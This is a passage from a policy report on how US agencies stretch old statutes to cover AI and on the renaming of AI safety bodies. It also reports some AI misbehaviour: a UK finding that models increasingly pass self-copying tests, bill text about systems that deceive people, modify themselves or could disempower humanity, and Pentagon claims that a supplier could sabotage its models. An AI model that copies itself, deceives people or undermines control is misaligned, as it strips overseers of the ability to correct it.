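| Law behind the select-agent list | "safeguard and security measures" | Controls on AI tools for designing organisms | The health department reads its own power narrowly |
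| Communications Act, section 606(c) | A "device" that emits electromagnetic radiation | Closing data centres in an emergency | The device must be suitable as an aid to navigation, and no president has used the section |

The survey rated as most promising export controls, contract conditions, consumer protection and the emergency economic powers law, which later reached the Supreme Court over tariffs. Agencies already use most of these laws on technology companies. Officials had restricted chip exports to China since 2022, for example, and the trade commission had made companies delete models built from illegally collected data.

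The readings in the lower rows may fit the literal wording of the laws, but they would surprise the legislators who voted for them. For example, a data centre emits electromagnetic radiation, but so do household appliances, and Congress was thinking of radio stations that might guide enemy aircraft. The survey doesn't estimate the odds that any of its readings would survive a lawsuit, because too much would depend on how officials carried them out.

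### The end of deference and the major questions doctrine

For forty years, agencies had an advantage in such lawsuits. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently. This made it easier for agencies to apply old statutes to technologies that Congress had never heard of.

The Court ended this rule in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Herring fishers had objected to paying for federal observers, which could cost about $710 a day. The statute let the government put observers on board but did not say whether herring boats had to pay for them. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may learn from an agency's expertise and must respect any discretion Congress has given it. An agency can therefore no longer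 win just because the text is unclear, but a legislator who wants an agency to keep up with AI can still write "as the secretary determines" into a definition.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic and political significance needs clear authorisation from Congress, and a plausible reading of broad words is not enough. The US Supreme Court applied this doctrine to two Covid-19 measures. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had banned evictions across most of the country, reasoning that evicted people would move into crowded homes and spread the virus. It relied on a 1944 law that lets federal health officials make rules they judge necessary to stop diseases from spreading between states, and that mentions measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. The Court blocked the ban in August 2021. In January 2022 it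 blocked a workplace safety agency's rule that would have required about 84 million workers to be vaccinated or take weekly tests.

On the same day, the Court allowed the health department to require vaccination for staff at hospitals and clinics that take federal health money. All three measures relied on general wording about health or safety. The hospital rule probably survived because health officials had long set conditions for hospitals, while the workplace agency had never regulated a danger that people also face at home and at sporting events.

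The Supreme Court has treated it as a warning sign when an agency claims to find a new power in an old statute, or when Congress has considered a similar measure and not passed it. This is a problem for anyone applying old laws to emerging technologies, because regulating a new technology under an old statute is, almost by definition, a new use of that statute.

But the doctrine applies to large claims of power, and not every AI rule makes one. If a president revived Biden's reporting duty, a court could well uphold it, because it would affect perhaps a dozen companies, cost each of them little and stop nobody from training a model. An order that used the allocation power to forbid training above 10²⁶ operations without a licence would very likely fail in court unless Congress acted first. It would control an industry on which much of the stock market depends, under a law that no president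 had used in this way, after members of Congress had proposed AI licensing and failed to enact it.

Supporters of the major questions doctrine, such as Justice Neil Gorsuch, say it keeps the biggest decisions with elected legislators. Justice Elena Kagan has objected that Congress uses broad words on purpose, because it knows it cannot foresee every problem. She says the doctrine lets judges disregard those words when they dislike the result. Her objection has some force for catastrophic risks, where an agency may have to act before anyone has seen the danger. The Court has never said how large a question must be to count as "major", so an agency may work on a rule for years before learning whether the doctrine applies to it.

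### Greenhouse gases as an "air pollutant"

Climate policy is the longest test of how far a broad legal term can reach. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set standards for any "air pollutant" from new vehicles that, in its judgement, contributes to pollution that may endanger public health or welfare. The Act defines "air pollutant" to include practically any substance that enters the air. Congress wrote most of this language in 1970, with smog in mind.

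In 1999 a group of campaigners petitioned the EPA to regulate carbon dioxide from new cars. The agency refused in 2003, saying that the Clean Air Act did not give it that power and that using it would be unwise even if it did. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that greenhouse gases fit the act's definition of "air pollutant", and that the agency could decline to regulate them only for reasons connected to the statute. Justice Antonin Scalia objected in his dissent that on this reading a Frisbee would be an air pollutant. Outsiders had used a broad term to compel an agency that did not want to act, which is hard to explain if wording only records what officials already want.

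The EPA concluded in December 2009 that greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare. Lawyers call this the "endangerment finding". The first vehicle standards based on it followed in 2010, eleven years after the petition.

Another part of the act, however, requires permits for large new sources that emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year. That is a lot of soot but very little carbon dioxide, and even a large apartment block can emit that much. Applied literally to greenhouse gases, these thresholds would have raised applications for one type of permit from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000. The EPA tried to solve this by raising the threshold for greenhouse gases to as much as 100,000 tons. In 2014 the Court held that an agency cannot rewrite numbers in a statute, although it let the EPA regulate greenhouse gases from plants that already needed permits for other pollutants.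 An agency that applies an old definition to a new danger also takes on the thresholds and deadlines attached to that definition.

The EPA's most ambitious reading, in its 2015 Clean Power Plan, never took effect. The plan relied on the phrase "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. Earlier rules had mostly required cleaner equipment at each plant, but the EPA now read "system" to include moving electricity production from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016, then rejected that reading in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the first majority opinion to use the name "major questions doctrine". By then the industry had cut its emissions by more than the plan required for 2030, largely because gas and renewable power had become cheaper, so the legal defeat affected emissions less than either side had expected.

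In February 2026 the EPA repealed the endangerment finding and all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. It relied mainly on legal arguments, citing *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine. The agency now reads the Clean Air Act's section on vehicles as covering pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, but not gases that warm the whole planet. States and health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington. They can point out that the Supreme Court has never overturned *Massachusetts*, and that the act defines "welfare" to include effects on weather and climate.

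The broad reading supported vehicle standards for about sixteen years. The first Trump administration weakened the standards but left the EPA's finding in place. Biden's AI reporting duty ended within hours of his leaving office. The EPA's finding lasted longer partly because, unlike an executive order, it had gone through public comment and rested on a large scientific record, so a successor had to go through a similar process to remove it.

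### Tariffs under the emergency economic powers law

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" many transactions that involve foreigners. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* notes that IEEPA was the sole or main basis for 65 of the 71 emergencies that presidents had declared under the modern emergencies law. Most of these led to sanctions.

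Biden's AI order used this law too. It told the Commerce Department to make cloud computing companies identify their foreign customers. The rule that the department proposed in January 2024 would also have made companies report any deal that might let a foreigner train a powerful model usable for cyberattacks. Biden relied on an emergency that Barack Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign hackers, rather than declaring a new one over AI.

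In 2025 Trump used the same statute, IEEPA, to impose tariffs on goods from most of the world, citing emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits. IEEPA does not mention tariffs, but the government argued that the power to "regulate" "importation" included the power to tax imports. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* on 20 February 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts observed that the government was claiming an enormous power based on two words separated by sixteen others in the statute.

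The six justices disagreed about their reasoning. Roberts, Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied partly on the major questions doctrine and saw no exception to it for emergencies. Kagan and the two other liberal justices thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. Brett Kavanaugh, in dissent, argued that tariffs are a traditional way to regulate imports and that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

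The ruling mainly held that a power to regulate does not include a power to tax, so it weakens AI controls less than such a major ruling might be expected to. A charge on foreigners' use of American AI models would now be unlawful under IEEPA. Identity checks on foreign cloud customers, or a ban on renting chips to a named foreign laboratory, look much more like the investigating and prohibiting that the statute mentions. A rule for an American company training a model for American customers was doubtful even before the ruling, because no foreigner is involved.

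IEEPA is harder to apply to a model released for anyone to download, because it exempts "informational materials" and personal communications. In 2020 federal judges relied on those exemptions to stop Trump from using the law to ban the video app TikTok, and a developer who wanted to publish a dangerous model would surely cite those rulings. The government could answer that a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, are computer instructions that no human can read. It is unclear which side would win.

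On the day he lost the case, Trump announced a new global tariff under the Trade Act of 1974, which explicitly mentions import surcharges but limits them to 15 per cent and to 150 days unless Congress extends them. This is fairly good evidence that wording can matter by itself, because the same president wanted much the same thing before and after the ruling, but the second law allowed only a lower tariff for a limited time.

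### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Officials who want fewer safeguards on a technology can also use broad terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two, arguing that its models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI.

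On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from defence work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide its models without the restrictions. The second threat seems to contradict the first, which treats the company as a security risk. Both statutes were broad enough for him to make these threats.

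Anthropic refused, and Hegseth chose the first option. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026) reported that the government had previously given that label only to companies from adversary nations, such as China's Huawei. Hegseth relied on two statutes with similar definitions.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
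| What they might do | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

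The government argued that a military cannot depend on a supplier it does not trust. In a memorandum, the Pentagon argued that Anthropic's terms gave it an "operational veto", and that the company might disable or alter a model during a war. The government later dropped the claim about interference with models already in use and argued instead that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update. AFPI, a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, argued that a supplier's power to withhold or change a critical technology is a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. This is a serious concern with AI in particular. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao said, "This is a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

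Anthropic answered that it had negotiated openly over a contract, and that this was the opposite of sabotage. It gave evidence that it could not see, change or switch off models running on military systems, and that the Pentagon and its contractors tested each new model before use. It had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

In California, Judge Rita Lin sided with Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that section 3252 covers covert acts and hacking by adversaries, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by insisting on its terms, because otherwise the definition would not limit the secretary at all. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising the government in public. The Pentagon could still buy its AI from other companies.

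In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas reached the opposite result under the other statute. He pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that a dispute over a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. On free speech, he held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

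His reading depends on what two verbs mean. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Neither meaning requires a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the same list of verbs as describing deceptive acts by "nefarious actors". She warned that, on the majority's view, a contractor poses a risk whenever it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) also criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

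The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" explains part of the conflict between the rulings. An American company in an open contract dispute fits the second phrase much more easily. But "manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage, and courts often read the last word of a list in light of the others, so Henderson's reading of the verbs is at least as natural. The wording cannot explain why the courts also disagreed about free speech, or why they saw the same facts so differently. Lin noted, for example, that when Claude refused tasks for the CDC, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and that the company helped to fix the problem. The appeals court deferred far more to the Pentagon on national security. It had already done so in April, when it refused to suspend the designation during what it called an active military conflict, according to the Civil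 Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Until the full court acts, the September ruling stands. In the California case, an appeal against Lin's earlier temporary order reached the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, in April.

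Congress wrote both definitions to deal with hidden flaws in equipment, but the Pentagon applied them to a company that wanted limits on autonomous weapons. Safety advocates who want a president to interpret "national defense" broadly should expect other presidents to do the same with other terms, for purposes the advocates dislike.

### Old law or new law?

Reinterpreting an existing law is faster than passing a new one. The Commerce Department was collecting reports on AI models within three months of Biden's order, while Congress has still not passed a general law requiring such reports. If an AI system or an engineered virus were causing serious harm, officials would have to use existing statutes rather than wait for a new one.

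How long a policy lasts depends more on the form of the decision than on the age of the statute behind it, as the EPA's finding and Biden's order show. A new statute usually outlasts both agency rules and executive orders. *Loper Bright* may also help some reinterpretations last, because once a court has decided that a broad reading is the best one, a later administration can no longer replace it just by offering another reasonable reading.

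Both sides have a case on whether applying the Defense Production Act to AI has democratic consent. The Congress that passed the Act in 1950 was not voting on AI, but later Congresses added homeland security and critical infrastructure to its definition of "national defense", and they could have written something narrower. Congress cannot easily correct a reading it dislikes, because a president who benefits from the reading can veto the correction, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. At the hearing on tariffs, Gorsuch called this problem a "one-way ratchet" of power towards the president.

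It seems sensible to use old laws to collect information, set conditions on federal money and respond in the first weeks of an emergency, but to ask Congress for a new law before licensing or banning a technology. Courts are likely to require roughly that division anyway.

In 2020, Trump tried to ban TikTok under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), but judges blocked the ban within weeks. Congress then took until April 2024 to pass a new law that named the app and required its Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court upheld that law unanimously in January 2025. Trump, who had changed his mind about the app, took office three days later and declined to enforce the law for a year, until a new joint venture took over the American business.

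## Official renaming: from "safety" to "security" and from "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

Officials can rename something without changing the law, whereas reinterpreting a law means applying its existing words to something new. In 2025, for example, President Trump told officials to call the Department of Defense the Department of War. Only Congress can change the department's name in statute, and its legal powers stayed the same.

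A new name does not by itself change a legal definition or a public body's job. Changing a definition can bring a company under a law or release it, and a minister can change a public body's instructions, staff and money without renaming it. Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025, and a year later Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". The federal definition of AI stayed the same, but the institutes' work changed, though much less in Britain than in the United States.

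### The British institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, carry out research and share the results with other governments. Its founding paper listed four subjects for testing: abilities that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, harm to society, the security of the systems themselves, and loss of control.

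On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said its work would not change. This was nearly true, because bias had never been its main subject, though it had done some work on it, including early tests of whether chatbots gave different career advice to people from different backgrounds.

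The institute continued to work on loss of control. Its May 2025 research agenda included autonomous AI systems and methods for keeping them under human control. In July it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In December it reported that leading models' success rate on simplified tests of the skills needed to copy themselves had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025.

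The renaming does not seem to have reduced the institute's funding either. In 2023 the government gave £100 million to the taskforce that became the institute. After the renaming, the institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

### The American institute

The US AI Safety Institute was part of NIST, the standards agency inside the Commerce Department. It was always much smaller than the British institute, and Congress gave it about $10 million for 2024. That August it signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The two institutes then jointly tested the companies' new models for skill in biology, hacking and software development.

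Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025, and the director of the US AI Safety Institute left in February. In March, NIST sent the institute's outside partners a revised agreement. The old version had asked them for skills in "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". The new one removed those terms and asked them to help reduce "ideological bias". On 3 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

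Lutnick told CAISI to evaluate "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, look for hidden flaws in foreign models, and oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies. He did not mention loss of control. The word "demonstrable" makes it harder to work on a danger that nobody has yet seen.

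CAISI's publications that September show that much of the old institute's work survived. CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones, which suited its new interest in competition. But it also reported finding security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI then fixed. The old institute could have done that work under its agreement with OpenAI.

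| Subject | British institute after February 2025 | American institute after June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Kept | Kept |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Kept | Kept |
| Loss of control | Kept, with new research money | Not among the announced tasks |
| Bias and fairness | Dropped | Fairness dropped; "ideological bias" added |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | New team on criminal misuse | Not among the announced tasks |
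| Foreign AI systems | No special role | Added |

### Whether "security" protected the work

One defence of the new names is that they helped the institutes survive. Three days before Kyle's announcement, the American vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Many Republicans associated "safety" with censorship. The British institute needed American companies to share their models, and the American one needed Trump's appointees to keep it open, so both had reason to drop the word. The British institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, so by his account the new name was more accurate.

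Critics thought the new name narrowed the institute's work. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said he was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly cut bias from the renamed institute's scope. A test for bioweapons may never reveal the harm a biased welfare or hiring system does to the people it treats unfairly. Dropping bias is a loss, but a body that concentrates on a few catastrophic dangers might handle them better, and British regulators already deal with discrimination.

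The two cases suggest that the names themselves had little effect. Both governments removed "safety", but only the American one left loss of control off its list. Britain kept the same government and minister through the change, and its institute carried on much as before. In the United States, a new president had different priorities, and his officials rewrote the institute's instructions three months before they changed its name. The new name may have protected the American work from closure, though nobody can say whether Lutnick would have closed an institute that was still called "safety".

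An agency's narrow name may not limit its powers for long. Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that one of them, the SAFE AI Act, would let CAISI limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities and require them to maintain "meaningful human oversight". In effect, CAISI could forbid a company from fully automating its AI research. CAISI would have stronger powers over loss of control than any American body has had, though its name contains neither "safety" nor "security". The SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft, with one Republican backer, and most of it would take effect 18 months after enactment.

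### One word for safety and security

English speakers usually use "safety" for accidents and "security" for deliberate attacks, but many languages have one ordinary word for both, such as *anquan* in Chinese, *Sicherheit* in German and *seguridad* in Spanish. The natural Chinese translation of the British institute's name is the same before and after the February 2025 renaming, so someone reading in Chinese could easily miss a change that caused much discussion in London.

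The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so it covers dangers that English-speaking governments divide between offices. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024, applies it to poisoned training data, cyberattacks and the possibility that AI might one day seize control from people. The word also covers political security, and Chinese *anquan* standards for chatbots include tests for content that might undermine the state. An American diplomat who proposes talks on "AI safety" with accidents in mind could therefore receive a reply about controlling information. Negotiators can avoid this by naming the specific danger, such as an AI system that resists shutdown.

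However, using a broad term doesn't ensure that policy will be broad. The word *anquan* covers both chatbots' political answers and loss of control, so Chinese officials still have to decide how many people work on each.

### Executive Order 14434

Trump signed the order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026) on 29 September 2026. It requires agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026) quotes the order's text, which states that agencies "will not acknowledge" the terms "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" where the order applies. The order gives no date for the switch, applies only as far as the law permits, and does not require officials to rewrite old regulations, contracts or grants.

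The order gives "Super Intelligence" the existing federal definition of artificial intelligence. That definition, in *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, covers "a machine-based system" that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, for objectives that people have set. It also describes how such systems perceive their surroundings, build models from those perceptions and use the models to work out options. A chatbot and a program that recommends films both fit this definition, which doesn't require a system to be better than a person at anything.

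The order could still lead to a change in the law. It gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition of "Super Intelligence" and say what should happen to the existing definition of AI. No draft seems to have become public by early December, but the order has Kratsios submit the proposal to the president, so he may have met the deadline privately.

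Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", as reported in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The order adds that modern systems do far more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence, and that the old term does not convey their promise. This argument has some merit, since the computer scientist John McCarthy used "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop, long before machines could write legal briefs. But while the new name suits the best systems better, it is a poor description of simpler ones such as spam filters. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, the only consultation the order cites is an online poll. Trump asked his followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", with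 no option to keep "artificial intelligence", and 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence".

The administration did not present the name as a warning. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that on the day of the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

### Mixed usage and open refusal

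The White House itself took several weeks to switch. On 2 October, Inside the Suits found that the government's AI.gov website used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". By 29 October the site had become "SI.gov" and no longer used "AI". Some officials also applied the new name retroactively. A fact sheet issued with the order referred to the Biden administration's "SI policies", although that administration had not used the term.

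*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found in December that officials had mostly complied but that some agencies used both terms. A State Department page called an agreement on supply chains its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", then used "AI" four times further down. The Department of Energy announced grants to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the twelve projects it listed from its science office had "AI" in their names. Those are the names of existing research projects, so readers have to search for the old term to find them.

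The day after Trump signed the order, California Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to go on writing "artificial intelligence", whatever "rebranded or different terminology" Washington adopted. Companies therefore have to deal with both terms. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey advises them to manage two vocabularies that may describe the same systems in some settings but perhaps not in all. For example, a San Francisco developer could report an incident under California's AI law and also answer a federal questionnaire about its "SI systems". This is only a nuisance as long as both governments mean the same thing, but it would become a legal problem if Congress gave "Super Intelligence" a different meaning.

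Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, objected that the term already means something else. He promised that when Democrats take control of Congress in 2027, it would use "SI" only for a frontier language model at or near superintelligence. Trump has called people who still write "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", but the order does not apply to Congress, which is free to use other terms.

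### Singling out systems that exceed human ability

Lieu uses "superintelligence" in its usual sense. AI researchers and campaigners use the word for a hypothetical system that is better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risk, published a widely signed statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and the public supported it.

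If Congress now passed a law saying "no person shall develop Super Intelligence" and used the order's definition, the law would ban developing spam filters. To avoid this, drafters would have to add a condition, such as "Super Intelligence that exceeds human ability across most fields", which sounds redundant. Or they could pick another term and define it. Lawyers can do this without much trouble, but deciding what the definition should say is harder.

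A week before Trump signed his order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban "artificial superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. News reports described the ban as applying to systems that exceed human cognition, but *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' own summary, uses the phrase "match or exceed" and includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Under that wording, a system that only matched people across a broad range of tasks would count, though most researchers would call it artificial general intelligence rather than superintelligence. Some models already on sale might qualify, depending on how broad the range has to be and which people the tester compares them with. Developers would need to know whether their systems were covered,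 because people who violated the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

Their definition also covers any system that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". This is much closer to the danger that worries them, but no one can safely test for it directly. The bill therefore also bans systems with certain "precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. Existing models can deceive people, at least in experiments, so this clause, read strictly, would apply to much more than superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026) notes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill has little chance in the present Congress.

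The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an earlier bipartisan bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, uses separate terms for existing systems and the kind its sponsors fear. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. According to a summary by Congress Docket, it defines an "advanced" system by the amount of computing used in training, and "artificial superintelligence" by abilities such as operating autonomously for long periods and outperforming people. Officials could apply the computing test, which has the weaknesses of any such threshold, even while they disagreed about whether a system was superintelligent.

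Trump's officials already had a way to single out powerful models. In June 2026, four months before he banned the term "AI", Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order that created the category of "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models belong to it, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence.

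These terms cover quite different systems:

| System | "Super Intelligence" in the September order | "Artificial superintelligence" in the Sanders–Casar summary | "Covered frontier model" in the June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spam filter that learns from examples | Yes | No | No |
| A self-taught chess program that beats every human player | Yes | No, because it has only one skill | No |
| A model that matches people at most intellectual work | Yes | Yes | Only if it is good enough at cyberattacks |
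| A model that is superhuman at designing viruses but poor at hacking | Yes | Only if it could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment | No |

The June order is the most practical of the three because only it gives a named official the job of deciding. But it covers a single danger, so it would not apply to a model that could design a pandemic virus. The Sanders–Casar bill's ban on precursor characteristics would probably cover that model.

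### What Kratsios could propose

If Kratsios keeps the existing definition and replaces the term throughout the US Code, every law will cover what it covered before. Congress will spend some time on cross-references, and anyone who wants to legislate on superhuman systems will still need another term for them.

A narrower definition would be riskier. If "Super Intelligence" meant only systems that exceed human ability, and this replaced the definition of AI, the law would have a clear term for the extreme case, but ordinary AI could drop out of statutes that rely on the old definition. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, expects changes to affect the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act, and the laws that authorise NIST's work on AI standards and other agencies' research. A NIST scientist who tests medical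 software for errors might find that her programme no longer covered it.

Congress could avoid both problems by keeping the present definition of AI and adding a separate one for systems with specified dangerous abilities. The new category could have any name not already used for other systems. Wiley thinks Kratsios's proposals will probably resemble his September speech to the UN Security Council, in which he stressed growth and scientific discovery and warned governments against new international bodies that might hold back innovation. Someone with those priorities has little reason to write a definition that makes a ban easier.

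### The effect on laws about extreme risk

The new name might help action on catastrophic risk a little. Officials who once thought superintelligence sounded like science fiction now have to type the words in routine emails. A congressional aide who wants a hearing on superhuman AI no longer has to apologise for the term, because the president uses it. Trump drew a cautious conclusion from the name on 4 December, saying that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

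The new name also makes the public argument more confusing. When Trump wrote in November that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", he meant AI in general. Sanders wants to ban superintelligence in a much narrower sense. A voter who hears both could reasonably think that Sanders wants to ban all AI, and companies that oppose the bill have no reason to correct her. Campaigners who spent years teaching people that superintelligence was a special danger may have to find another word or explain each time which meaning they intend. There is no evidence that the White House chose the name to cause this confusion.

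On balance, the order probably makes it slightly harder to legislate on extreme risk, because lawmakers need public support as well as a workable definition. But the effect looks small so far, because members of Congress kept drafting bills using other terms. All three of the December bills that Hashim and colleagues describe concern frontier or advanced AI, and two of them appeared two months after the order.

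The administration also made its policy stricter after adopting the enthusiastic new name. In early October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, pointed out that it had no budget or statutory authority, and that the accord those companies had signed with Trump had no penalties or timeline. Two months later, the Force set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external "safety auditors". It used that term eighteen months after the government had removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute.
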